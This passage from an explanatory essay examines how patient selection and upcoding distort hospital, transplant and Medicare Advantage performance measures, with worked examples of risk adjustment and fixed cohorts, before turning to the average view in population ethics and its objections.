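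Another approach is to make decisions about the waiting list visible. Under CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), kidney transplant hospitals in a compulsory payment trial must publish their criteria for joining the list. They must also tell Medicare patients within ten days if the patients stop being eligible for organ offers, and explain why. A patient who knows about a refusal can challenge it or apply elsewhere, although disclosure doesn't prevent selection. The *European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) Consensus Statement on Outcome Measures* favours intention-to-treat analysis from listing onwards, but says that centres should still list everyone who meets nationally agreed criteria.

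### Missing outcomes

A fixed list is useful only if someone finds out what happened to the people on it. Those who leave a service are the hardest to trace and often have the worst outcomes.

Suppose the heart clinic refuses its twenty high-risk patients and ten of them die. The evaluator traces only ten of the twenty and finds eight alive. Among the 90 candidates with known outcomes, survival is 96%, well above the true 88.4% for all 100. The evaluator can still calculate that survival among the 100 was between 86.4%, if all ten missing patients died, and 96.4%, if all ten lived. With this many patients missing, the range is too wide to show whether refusing patients did any harm.

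Counting every untraced person as a failure gives the provider a reason to keep in touch, though it penalises clinics whose patients often move house. Records that the provider doesn't control, like those SRTR uses for deaths, are better where they exist. Microsoft's engineers take a similar approach with Skype. In one test, a new way of delivering notifications kept the phone app awake for a few extra seconds, so it sent more of its usage records, and the success rate for calls appeared to change. Records from Skype's own servers were unaffected, so the engineers can compare the two sets to measure how much data the app has lost.

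### Quality of life when some people die

Some outcomes are missing because they don't exist. A patient who has died has no quality of life to measure a year later, however good the records are. Statisticians call this *truncation by death*.

Of the clinic's twenty high-risk patients, ten would survive with or without surgery, six would survive only with it, and four would die either way. Suppose the first ten would have a quality of life of 80 out of 100 without surgery and 85 with it, while the six whom surgery saves would have a quality of life of 50.

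| | With surgery | Without surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 16 | 10 |
| Average quality of life, survivors | 71.9 | 80 |
| Average over all twenty, counting death as zero | 57.5 | 40 |

Surgery benefits sixteen of the twenty patients and harms none, yet average quality of life among survivors falls by eight points because the six people it saves have lower scores than the other survivors. Counting each death as zero keeps all twenty in the average and gives a sensible answer here. But someone has to choose that value, and if death counted as 50, saving the six would add nothing to the score.

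*Principal stratification*, which the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin set out in 2002, avoids that decision. It sorts people by what would happen to them under each treatment, then measures quality of life only among those who would survive either way. In this example, those are the first ten, for whom surgery adds five points. Treatment doesn't change how each person would respond, so this group is also a fixed population.

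Nobody can tell which patients would have survived with or without surgery, though. An evaluator with trial data would see sixteen survivors of surgery, ten with a score of 85 and six with 50. If surgery never kills anyone who would have lived without it, the survival rates show that ten of the sixteen would have lived anyway, but not which ten. Their average score could be anywhere from 64 to 85, so the effect of surgery on them could be anything from a loss of sixteen points to a gain of five. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions. The method also leaves out the six people surgery saved, so it can only supplement a count of survivors.

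### Newcomers and rolling cohorts

A fixed list goes out of date. If an evaluator judged the heart clinic for ten years on the 100 people who were candidates in the first year, the clinic would have no reason to treat anyone who fell ill later. The score would also decline as those 100 people aged, however good their care was.

The usual answer is a *rolling cohort*, in which the evaluator starts a new list at regular intervals and follows each one for a limited time. SRTR's figure for deaths after listing works roughly this way, covering a two-year period and including everyone who joined the list before the period ended and was alive when it began. SRTR stops counting kidney patients seven years after they join, and other patients after five, so that the figure stays relevant to people joining now. New patients enter the count as they arrive, and a centre can't remove them afterwards.

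This only partly solves the problem, because a provider's treatment of this year's list can affect who is on the next one. Suppose the heart clinic refuses its high-risk candidates and scores 88.4%. Family doctors notice and from then on send only the eighty low-risk patients, so the clinic scores 98% every year. After three years its average annual score is 94.8%, higher than the 94.4% it would have earned by treating everyone. Each list was fixed before the clinic acted on it, but the clinic's earlier refusals had shaped the later lists. An evaluator can prevent this by drawing each new list from a group the clinic doesn't influence, such as all new diagnoses in the district, but the score then depends less on the clinic.

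## Risk adjustment and the selection it leaves

Following up everyone on a list takes time and money, and many evaluators only have records of the people a provider treated. Risk adjustment uses only those records. It compares the number of deaths among a provider's patients with the number expected if a typical provider had treated them, so a surgeon who takes sicker patients is judged against a higher expected number of deaths.

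### Observed and expected deaths

The calculation has three steps:

1. Analysts fit a model to past cases that predicts each patient's chance of dying from recorded characteristics, such as age and kidney disease.
2. They add up the predictions for everyone the provider treated, which gives the expected number of deaths.
3. They divide the observed number of deaths by the expected number. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than the model predicted.

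In *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* (2016), McAllister, Ludman and colleagues built a risk model for coronary stenting in England and Wales. Every patient starts with a score of −6.089. For a 75-year-old man with diabetes in the second of five urgency groups, the model adds 1.528 for the diabetes and the urgency, and 0.055 for each year of age above 64.8. The total, −4.0, is the logarithm of his odds of dying within 30 days, which is equivalent to a 1.8% chance.

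New York then multiplies each hospital's ratio by the statewide death rate to get an adjusted rate. According to the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018), 3.14% of bypass patients died at Maimonides Medical Center in 2015, compared with 2.11% at Buffalo General Hospital. But the model predicted 2.28% at Maimonides and 1.25% at Buffalo. The adjusted rates were 2.14% at Maimonides and 2.62% at Buffalo, reversing their order, though neither differed significantly from the state average.

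Suppose a model correctly predicts that 2% of the hypothetical heart clinic's low-risk patients and 20% of its high-risk patients will die after surgery. If the clinic treats everyone, it can expect 5.6 deaths, the same number the model predicts, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1. If it refuses the high-risk group, both numbers fall to 1.6 and the ratio is still 1, so refusing those patients no longer improves the clinic's score.

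### When accepting a patient changes the score

This works only if accepting a patient leaves the expected score unchanged. Suppose a provider has O deaths against E expected, and considers a patient whose true chance of dying is p and whose predicted chance is q. Accepting the patient changes the expected ratio by

(p − q·O/E)/(E + q).

Adding a patient worsens a provider's observed-to-expected ratio if p/q, the patient's true risk divided by their predicted risk, is higher than the current ratio. This follows from the rule for averages, because the ratio is an average of p/q across patients, weighted by predicted risk. Adjustment therefore removes the reason to avoid patients merely because they are high-risk, but leaves a reason to avoid those who are riskier than the model predicts.

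The table shows what happens if the model is wrong about the clinic's high-risk group, whose true death rate is 20%.

| Predicted death rate, high-risk group | Ratio if the clinic treats everyone | Ratio if it refuses the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.6/4.6 = 1.22 | 1.6/1.6 = 1 |
| 20% | 5.6/5.6 = 1 | 1.6/1.6 = 1 |
| 25% | 5.6/6.6 = 0.85 | 1.6/1.6 = 1 |

With a prediction of 15%, refusal pays again. With a prediction of 25%, the clinic would do well to seek out high-risk patients.

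In practice, the reward for refusal could be larger than in the top row. A model fitted to a whole state normally gets the total number of deaths right, so if it predicts too few deaths in one group, it must predict too many in another. If every clinic had this clinic's mix of patients, a model that predicted 15% mortality for the high-risk group would predict 3.25% for the low-risk group. A clinic that treated everyone would then score 1, and one that refused the high-risk group would score 1.6/2.6, or 0.62, without being any better at surgery.

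### Why selection can survive adjustment

Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why providers might still select patients. One is that doctors know more about their patients than any database contains. Suppose ten of the clinic's high-risk patients are sturdy, with a 10% chance of dying in surgery, and ten are frail, with a 30% chance. A surgeon can tell them apart at the bedside, but the difference isn't in the records, so the model gives all twenty a 20% chance. If the surgeon accepts only the sturdy ones, the clinic can expect 2.6 deaths in total against a prediction of 3.6, a ratio of 0.72.

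Selection of this kind can also bias the model against surgeons who still accept frail patients. If most surgeons in the state refuse these patients, analysts who refit the model will find that only about 10% of "high-risk" patients die. A clinic that still accepts all twenty can then expect 5.6 deaths against a prediction of 3.6, a ratio of 1.56, which puts pressure on its surgeons to refuse frail patients too.

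Weak providers have a further reason to avoid the sick if skill matters most in difficult cases. Suppose a poor surgeon loses 2% of low-risk patients, like everyone else, but 30% of high-risk ones. Treating everyone gives a ratio of 7.6/5.6, or 1.36, while treating only low-risk patients gives 1, the same as a good surgeon would get with those patients. Even if the refused patients end up with someone better, the ratings no longer show that the surgeon is weak. The evidence that skill matters more for the sick is circumstantial. For instance, Dranove and colleagues cite a finding that sicker patients are willing to travel further and pay more for a high-quality provider.

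The remaining reason to refuse high-risk patients is caution. Even if the model is right on average, a surgeon may fear that a run of bad luck with very sick patients would ruin a reputation, and that an equally lucky run would do less good. The strength of this reason depends on the score. At the clinic, deaths among the low-risk patients typically differ from the expected number by about 1.3 (one standard deviation), while deaths among all 100 patients typically differ by about 2.2. A surgeon who worries about the number of excess deaths takes a bigger gamble by treating everyone. But because expected deaths are also higher, the typical variation in the ratio of actual to expected deaths falls from 0.78 to 0.39. Under a ratio like New York's, a cautious surgeon who trusted the model would have some reason to accept high-risk patients. Surgeons who distrust the model, or who think mainly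 about the next death, may still refuse them.

### Accuracy for the highest-risk patients

The better models are fairly accurate on average. McAllister and colleagues sorted patients into 100 bands of predicted risk and found that predicted deaths matched actual deaths well, and only slightly less well when they tested the model on a later year. The New York State Department of Health found its models reasonably accurate for both very ill and relatively healthy patients.

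These tests can't rule out selection within a risk band. In the example of the sturdy and frail patients, the original model passes perfectly because 20% of the high-risk group would die, as predicted. The surgeon still gains by turning away the frail patients.

The British model omits something a doctor might know, which is how well the heart's main chamber pumps, because hospitals had not recorded it for half of the patients. Among patients with a recorded measurement, those with poor function had about five times the odds of dying, though the estimate fell to about twice the odds when the researchers filled in the missing values statistically. Including the measure barely improved the model's overall ability to separate patients who died from those who survived, so an analyst could reasonably drop it. But it would be very useful to a doctor deciding whether to accept a particular patient.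 McAllister and colleagues point out that doctors rarely know it before emergency stenting, so it would mainly help them select patients for planned procedures.

Standard models seem to be less reliable for very high-risk patients. *Mortality risk prediction in high-risk patients undergoing coronary artery bypass grafting* found, using data from Brazil and China, that a model designed for high-risk patients outperformed two widely used general ones. *Short-Term Outcomes of Impella-Supported High-Risk Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in Surgically Ineligible Patients* found that patients who had stenting after an assessment for bypass surgery died at 1.4 times the rate predicted by a standard surgical score. Surgeons may have turned some of them down for good reasons that the score does not account for. However, the score predicts deaths after surgery, and these patients had stenting instead,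 so the comparison is only suggestive.

In New York, however, researchers calculated stenting results with and without patients in cardiogenic shock, and including those patients made no significant difference to the adjusted death rates of hospitals or doctors (Healio, 2017). The risk adjustment apparently worked for the shock patients whom doctors chose to treat, but it might have worked less well for those they refused.

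### Leaving out the sickest patients

If doctors don't trust the risk adjustment, a regulator can exclude the patients they most fear treating from the score. Since 2006, New York has excluded patients who were in cardiogenic shock before heart surgery from its published results. The state's Department of Health explains that surgery may be these patients' best chance of survival, that registry data don't always show how great the risk is, and that it wanted doctors to be able to accept them without worrying about their ratings. The rule removed 610 cases in three years, or 1% of all heart operations.

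New York made a similar change for stenting in the same year, and treatment rates for shock patients suggest it helped. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that heart attack patients in shock became 28% more likely to have the procedure in New York, compared with 9% in states whose policy had not changed, a relative increase of about 17%. Deaths among these patients fell by 24%, according to Periop Leader (2016), though some of them might have been avoided anyway. New York doctors still treated a smaller share of shock patients than doctors elsewhere.

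A score that excludes some patients doesn't measure how well doctors treat them. If an evaluator dropped the high-risk group from the heart clinic's score, the clinic would have no reason to refuse those patients, but its ratio would be 1 whether four or eight of them died.

An exclusion also gives doctors a reason to exaggerate how sick a patient is. Labelling a dying patient as in shock removes a likely death from the count, and cardiologists quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *Public reporting of PCI may dissuade physicians from treating high-risk patients* say strict criteria are necessary for this reason. But some very sick patients narrowly miss strict criteria, so their deaths still count. For stenting, New York excluded only patients in *refractory* shock, which does not respond to treatment, and the same cardiologists thought this exclusion might be too narrow.

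Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports* says that the state has since removed all emergency stenting from its reports on individual doctors, starting with the 2018–2021 edition, after concerns about avoidance of high-risk patients and exaggerated diagnoses. Hospital-level reports still include these cases. This seems a sensible compromise, because somebody still checks the results but no single doctor has to answer for a death in an emergency.

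### Pooling several years

Small numbers make adjusted rates erratic. In 2015, the adjusted death rates of New York's 38 bypass hospitals ranged from zero to 12.6%, but only one hospital's rate differed significantly from the state average. At a hospital in Syracuse with 31 operations, one death produced an adjusted rate of 4.75%, with a margin of error from 0.06% to 26.44%.

New York therefore combines three years of results for individual surgeons, as do the British audits described in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*. Tripling the number of patients reduces the typical random swing in a ratio by about 42%, which should reassure a cautious surgeon. Combining years also makes the figures less current. New York published its 2013–2015 results in February 2018, and a surgeon who has improved must wait years for old deaths to drop out of the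 figures.

Pooling years of data does not correct errors in the risk model. If the clinic treats everyone and the model predicts that 15% of the high-risk group will die, the clinic's expected ratio is 1.22 after either one year or three. The longer record makes a regulator more likely to mistake the model's error for bad surgery.

### Richer data and private Medicare plans

Another response is to add information to the model so that fewer patients are riskier than it predicts. The largest test of this is Medicare Advantage, through which more than half of eligible Americans now get their Medicare benefits from private insurers. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, based on the member's risk score, and the insurer gains if the member's care costs less.

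Before 2004, Medicare paid insurers mainly according to characteristics such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's costs. It then began to phase in a formula with about seventy disease categories, which explained 11%. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, cite research suggesting that insurers can predict at least 20 to 25% of the variation, which left them room to choose members likely to cost less than the formula predicted.

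Brown and colleagues use a simple example to show how better adjustment can increase overpayment. In it, a third of people are healthy, a third have cancer in remission and a third are having chemotherapy. The old system pays the overall average cost for each person, and the new one pays separate averages for people with and without cancer.

| Member | Cost | Old payment | Old overpayment | New payment | New overpayment |
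|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Having chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | −5 | 9.5 | −3.5 |

Under the old system, an insurer does best by recruiting healthy people, for whom the government overpays by 3. Under the new one, it does best by recruiting people in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5. If people in remission cost 7 and the other cancer group cost 12, the overpayment would fall to 2.5. Whether the new system reduces the overpayment therefore depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score. In the Medicare data, costs vary much more among sick people.

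In surveys linked to Medicare records from 1994 to 2006, people who switched to private plans after the formula changed had higher risk scores than earlier switchers, relative to those who stayed in traditional Medicare. But they cost over $1,200 a year less than their scores predicted. The new formula put breast and prostate cancer in one category, although breast cancer is cheaper to treat. After the change, women in that category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not.

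Insurers must accept every applicant, so they probably attracted these people through advertising and the choice of benefits. Members in poor health were also more likely to leave, a kind of attrition also seen in recommender systems. The formula still underpaid for the sickest people, with those in the top 1% of scores costing nearly $6,000 more than the payment for them.

Brown and colleagues found no evidence that overpayments fell, and some sign that they rose, though with a wide margin of error. Their data stop three years after the change, and they mention a later study that found less selection in 2007 and 2008. But *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that the government will pay $76 billion, or 14%, more for private plan members in 2026 than they would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion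 of this to selection, meaning that members cost less than their scores predict. Insurers may not have sought these members out, since people who use little care for their level of illness may prefer private plans.

### Exaggerated diagnoses

Recording more illness lowers a provider's adjusted death rate, which may explain part of New York's early improvement. If the heart clinic recorded enough extra illness to raise its low-risk patients' predicted death rate from 2% to 3%, it could refuse the high-risk group and score 0.67 (1.6 deaths against 2.4 predicted) without preventing any deaths. New York checks samples of medical records and makes hospitals correct serious errors.

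Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that private plan members had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Some of the gap reflects fuller records, because diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare, so those doctors have less reason to list every condition. Arnold Ventures' *AV Comment Letter on 2027 MA Advance Notice* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the gap comes from health risk assessments and from plans' searches of members' charts for diagnoses.

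Medicare has responded by cutting all private plans' scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum, and phasing in a new formula designed to be less sensitive to differences in recording. MedPAC estimates that, before the cut, scores were 14% too high in 2024 and will be 10% too high in 2026. The cut will still leave 2026 scores about 4% too high, which will cost $22 billion. The uniform cut is also unfair to some plans. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that exaggerated by less than the cut, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% too high.

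The size of the problem is disputed. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for an industry group, cites an analysis by Medicare's leaders that puts the difference in recording at only 1.5 to 2%. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, reply that estimates vary but few people dispute the direction. The 1.5 to 2% figure covers only recording, so it does not challenge the larger estimate for selection.

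In UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), Michael Geruso suggests giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to exaggerate. This would reduce the reward for recording them, but insurers would also receive less for people who really have those conditions, which would give insurers more reason to avoid enrolling them. A regulator can't fully remove both incentives while insurers control the records.

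### Patients who never enter the ratio

Even a perfect model covers only the people a provider treats. The next table assumes accurate predictions and compares the clinic's ratio with one calculated over all 100 candidates in its intake cohort. Typical care would lead to 5.6 deaths among those 100.

| What happens to the high-risk group | Ratio, patients the clinic treats | Deaths among all 100 | Ratio, all 100 candidates |
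|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic operates | 1 | 5.6 | 1 |
| They go home untreated | 1 | 11.6 | 2.07 |
| A better heart centre operates | 1 | 4.6 | 0.82 |

Ordinary risk adjustment gives the clinic the same score in all three cases. It removes the reward for refusing patients but adds no penalty, so even a small reason to refuse, such as a shortage of intensive care beds or a surgeon's doubts about the model, can lead the clinic to turn a patient away.

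The last column combines risk adjustment with a fixed cohort, as the American measure of deaths on transplant waiting lists does. Clinics with sicker candidates need the adjustment for a fair comparison, and the fixed cohort keeps the six additional deaths in the count. If possible, the evaluator should also get the candidates' diagnoses from someone other than the clinic.

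## The average view in population ethics

A clinic's candidates already exist, so an evaluator can list them in advance. Other choices, such as whether to have a child, affect who will ever exist, and philosophers disagree about how to compare the populations that could result. On the *average view*, the better population is the one with higher average wellbeing, while on the *total view* it is the one with higher total wellbeing. So on the average view, changing who exists can be an improvement even if it helps nobody, whereas a clinic that turns people away only improves its score.

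### The case for averaging

The main attraction of the average view is that it avoids what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, each with a wellbeing of 100. Two trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a wellbeing of 1, would have twice as much total wellbeing. The second population is therefore better on the total view, and for any population of excellent lives there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. On the average view, the second population is far worse, however many people it contains.

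According to *Population Ethics*, an online guide, supporters of the total view reply that people are bad at imagining very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still good for the person living it.

*The Sum of Averages* (Grill, 2023) gives a more positive reason to average. Total welfare may be huge because a population is thriving or only because it is enormous. A high average means that people are generally doing well, though it can hide inequality. Grill also points out that we hope the people born in 2100 will have good lives, but not that there will be a lot of them.

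Few philosophers accept the average view. In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, Pressman (2015) acknowledges a near consensus that it is absurd, but argues that we should endorse it anyway, noting that every theory of population ethics seems to have unpalatable implications. That last claim is well supported, since Greaves describes a series of theorems proving that no theory can satisfy all of several principles that each look compelling. An objection to the average view therefore counts for little until we know what problems the alternatives have.

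### Choosing from behind a veil

The economist John Harsanyi gave averaging a more formal basis. Someone choosing between societies from behind a *veil of ignorance* doesn't know which member they will be. If they have an equal chance of being each of n people, their expected wellbeing is the sum of each person's wellbeing multiplied by 1/n, which is the society's average. To maximise expected wellbeing, they should choose the society with the highest average.

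John Rawls, who made the veil famous, agreed that people behind it would prefer the average view to the total view, since they would gain nothing from a larger population with a lower average. But he thought they would reject both, because they would have no basis for assuming equal chances and would want to protect themselves against being among the worst off. Philosophers still dispute the assumption of equal chances. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman argues that a version of it in recent work by Lara Buchak is untenable.

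Harsanyi's argument also assumes that the chooser is certain to exist. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare a population of four people with an average wellbeing of 50 to one of sixteen people with an average of 25. Someone certain to exist in either case would choose the first. But suppose there are twenty possible people, the chooser is equally likely to be any of them, and not existing counts as zero. The smaller population then offers a 4-in-20 chance of 50, an expected wellbeing of 10, and the larger one offers a 16-in-20 chance of 25, an expected wellbeing of 20. With a fixed pool of possible people, the same reasoning supports the total view.

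A defender can reply that nobody suffers from never existing, so it makes no sense to score non-existence as zero. That may be right, but it leaves unclear whom the chooser represents, because some people would exist under only one of the options.

The average view has another problem when the size of the population is uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people or twenty will ever live, and Ann will be one of them either way. A policy would take one unit of wellbeing from Ann if there are two people and give her five if there are twenty, without affecting anyone else. Her expected gain is two units. But the policy lowers the average by 0.5 in the small population and raises it by only 0.25 in the large one, so someone maximising the expected average would reject it. That goes against the interests of the only person affected, although the rule is meant to capture self-interest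 behind a veil of ignorance.

Tarsney and Thomas mention an alternative rule, from David McCarthy and colleagues, that divides the expected total by the expected number of people. Ann's policy is an improvement under this rule, because it raises the expected total by two and leaves the expected number at eleven.

### Averages over lives and over moments

A common objection to the average view is that it would favour killing people who are less happy than average. Whether it does depends on whether it averages wellbeing at each time or over whole lives. Suppose two people can each live for two periods, one with a wellbeing of 10 per period and the other with 4. If the second person dies painlessly after the first period, average wellbeing in the second period rises from 7 to 10. But the average over whole lives falls from 14 to 12, because the second person's life now contains 4 units instead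 of 8 and still counts as one of the two lives.

In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Hurka (1982) distinguishes six versions of the view by whether they add or average across people and across times, and in which order. Hurka shows that an objection to one version often doesn't apply to another, but doesn't defend any version. The next table applies the four versions that average across people to the two-person example.

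| Method | Both live for two periods | Second person dies after one |
|---|---|---|
| Add up each life, then average across lives | 14 | 12 |
| Average across people at each moment, then add up the moments | 14 | 17 |
| Average within each life, then average across lives | 7 | 7 |
| Average across people at each moment, then average the moments | 7 | 8.5 |

The second and fourth methods count the death as an improvement. The third counts it as neither better nor worse, but would count ending anyone's life as an improvement once their remaining years, however happy, were going to be less happy than their past ones. The first method, the *lifetime* version, is the one most philosophers now discuss. It counts an early death as an improvement only if the death makes that person's own life better, as when they would otherwise face nothing but suffering. Everyone who has been born stays in the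 denominator, just as a patient who dies after surgery still counts in the clinic's survival rate, so the only way to change who is counted is to affect who is born.

Hurka imagines that human lives so far have contained an average of 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best real lives reach about 1,000. A change in the climate means that future lives will contain only 90,000. On the lifetime version, it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. The second method in the table avoids this, because without people the average at each future moment would drop to zero. But it implies that a long enough history of barely worthwhile lives is better than a shorter history of wonderful ones, which is much like the Repugnant Conclusion.

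If only people are counted, the real past is less of a problem for the lifetime version than Hurka's imaginary one. Greaves and Ord note that living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would keep raising the average over all lives.

Hurka also asks why anyone should add up happiness across the moments of a life but average it across people, when the two problems look formally alike. One possible answer draws on Grill, who doubts that wellbeing at a moment means much on its own, since what matters to a person is how their life goes as a whole. If so, the lifetime version starts with whole lives and has no separate moments to add up.

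### Adding miserable people

Suppose only one person exists, in torment, with a wellbeing of −100. If a million more people come into existence at −99, average wellbeing rises to about −99, so on the average view the world has improved. This would be true even if the first person's wellbeing had fallen to −101. *Population Ethics* lists a similar case among the severe problems that leave the view with very little support.

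Grill accepts that lives of suffering always make things worse, and would average only over future lives that are worth living, valuing miserable lives in some other way. If their misery is simply added up, making a good population larger without changing its mix can turn it into a bad one, a strange result that *Population Ethics* describes for a related family of theories. Suppose the happy people average 50 and each miserable person subtracts 10. A population of 99 happy people and one miserable person scores 40, but a population ten times as large, with the same proportions, scores −50.

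The *Sadistic Conclusion* is that adding miserable people can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. The average view implies this whenever the good lives are below average and there are enough of them. In the earlier example of ten people at 10, adding one person at −1 lowered the average less than adding two people at 1 did. Larger populations allow more disturbing cases. If 1,000 people average 10, adding one person in torment at −100 lowers the average by 0.110, which is less than the 0.115 drop from adding thirteen people at 1.

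Defenders of the average view can point out that other theories have similar problems. Critical-level views also imply the Sadistic Conclusion if they subtract a positive amount from each life. The total view avoids it but implies the Repugnant Conclusion. This comparison helps defend the average view against the Sadistic Conclusion, but not against the case of a world in torment. Neither the total view nor these critical-level views imply that adding a million tormented people improves such a world.

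The average view also ranks a world with one blissful person above a world with ten billion people who are very slightly less happy. Grill thinks this is easier to accept than it seems. A world with one inhabitant would lack culture and diversity, and we may be reacting to that loss. To set the loss aside, Grill suggests imagining that we add exact copies of existing lives, which contribute nothing except their own wellbeing. Someone who sees little value in the copies already has some sympathy with averaging.

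### Ancient Egyptians

The lifetime version averages over everyone who ever lives. Whether it is good to have a child with a wellbeing of 50 therefore depends on whether everyone else averages more or less than 50, and so partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. It seems absurd that new evidence about the Egyptians' happiness could make it wrong for a couple to have a child. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit contributed the Egyptian example.

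A natural response is to count only people whose lives are still to come. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can bring people with identical values into conflict. In their example, with names added, Ada can create a person with a wellbeing of 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or a person at −1, who will live afterwards. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. Both want the highest average, but each counts only lives in their own future.

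| Ada creates | Ben creates | Average, by Ada's count | Average, by Ben's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If Ada creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and chooses one person at 6, which leaves Ada with an average of 3. If Ada creates the person at −1, Ben has to count that person and does better by creating three people at 5, which gives Ada an average of 3.5. Ada therefore creates the miserable person. Both would have preferred the outcome in the first row.

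### Adding up the averages of generations

Grill tries a different way to stop the happiness of ancient Egyptians from affecting the value of a birth today. The *sum-of-averages view* groups people by birth year, averages lifetime wellbeing within each group, and adds up the averages. This view also makes extinction a great loss, because every future year with happy births would have added to the total.

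Grill uses the year of birth because a later date would reward early deaths. Suppose each life were counted in the year it ended. One person dies in the first year with a lifetime wellbeing of 10, and two die in the second year with 90 each, so the yearly averages are 10 and 90, which add up to 100. If one of the two dies a year sooner and loses 10 in wellbeing, the averages become 45 and 90, and the sum rises to 135.

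Even with birth years, small shifts in the timing of births can greatly change the total. If 100 people, each with a wellbeing of 100, are born in the first year, none in the second and another 100 in the third, the sum of the yearly averages is 200. Delaying one birth from the first year to the second raises it to 300. Grill proposes reducing this effect by also averaging over births in the surrounding thirty years.

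The view also leads to the conclusion Hurka had noticed about long, barely worthwhile histories. By Grill's calculation, five billion years at an average of 1 would be as good as five million years at an average of 1,000. Grill is willing to accept this, but suggests that those who aren't could give extra weight to high averages.

In reply, Tarsney and colleagues question whether sharing a birth year is a good enough reason for one life to affect the value of another. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more to do with the Egyptians of her own time than we do. If animals count, a couple expecting to have a happy child might have reason to avoid a year when periodical cicadas hatch, because the child would raise the average more with fewer contemporaries. Physics adds another difficulty, since observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether two distant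 births happened at the same time.

Their most serious objection is the three-person example described earlier, in which everyone loses one unit of wellbeing and one birth moves to the second period. The sum of the two averages rises from 37 to 45 because of the Will Rogers effect, but the average across all three people falls from 21 to 20 and the total from 63 to 60. Both the average view and the total view therefore rank the change correctly. The objection holds even if a person born later would be a different person, because the other two people would still be worse off and someone with a wellbeing of 20 would have replaced someone with a wellbeing of 21.

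This is a strong reason to reject the sum-of-averages view, because a theory about wellbeing should not rank a change as an improvement if it harms everyone and changes nothing else that matters. Any view that adds up group averages has the same problem if a person could belong to different groups in different outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues point out that economists often use similar sums to compare climate policies, partly because such sums are convenient to calculate.

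### A large unaffected population

As mentioned earlier, the average view ranks options as a critical-level view would when a choice leaves enough people unaffected. The formula for adding several people to a group shows why. Suppose Z people with an average wellbeing of c will exist whatever happens, and an option adds k people whose wellbeing totals T. The overall average then differs from c by

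(T − ck)/(Z + k).

The numerator is the critical-level score, which is the total wellbeing of the k added people minus c for each of them. The average view can rank options differently from the critical-level score only because k is also in the denominator. If Z is a trillion and one option adds two people while another adds five, the denominators are almost identical, so the option with the higher critical-level score also has the higher average.

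Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how large Z must be. If one option adds k₁ people and has a critical-level score of V₁, and the other adds k₂ people and has a lower score of V₂, the average view is sure to favour the first once

Z > (k₁V₂ − k₂V₁)/(V₁ − V₂).

In an earlier example, ten billion people each had a wellbeing of 1, and raising them all to 2 produced a higher average than adding any number of people at 1.5. Now suppose other people also exist, each with a wellbeing of 0, and nothing anyone does will affect them.

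| Unaffected people | Average if the ten billion rise to 2 | Average if twenty billion join at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 0.18 | 0.31 |

With more than ten billion unaffected people, the average view switches to favouring the larger population, as the total view does.

The unaffected population in the real world is probably much larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth died each year. That is over 60 million times the number of people alive today. A defender of the average view could give small animals less weight, but past mammals weighted by brain cells and lifespan are still equivalent to about ten trillion people. Excluding animals still leaves roughly 100 billion past humans.

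The size of the unaffected population greatly changes what the average view implies about human extinction. Tarsney and Thomas consider a world of ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1, and a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent 100 quadrillion future lives, each with a wellbeing of 2. They ask how much wellbeing the current generation should give up to reduce that risk if the aim is to maximize expected average wellbeing. By their figures, with no unaffected population, reducing the probability by one in a billion would justify giving up only 0.0000002% of current wellbeing. With ten trillion unaffected individuals averaging zero, it would justify giving up 0.0004%. With 100 quintillion, a low estimate of the number of vertebrates that have ever lived, the figure is about 2%, almost exactly what the corresponding critical-level view implies.

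The result depends on c, which nobody knows. Most past animals had short lives and many died very young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average wellbeing is probably close to zero and may well be negative. If c is zero, the average view behaves like the total view, and adding 200,000 people at 1 is better than adding 1,000 people at 100. If c is −1, adding people at −0.5 is an improvement, as in the world of torment. If c is high, perhaps because flourishing civilisations exist elsewhere in the universe, adding enough people with good but below-average lives is worse than adding people in misery.

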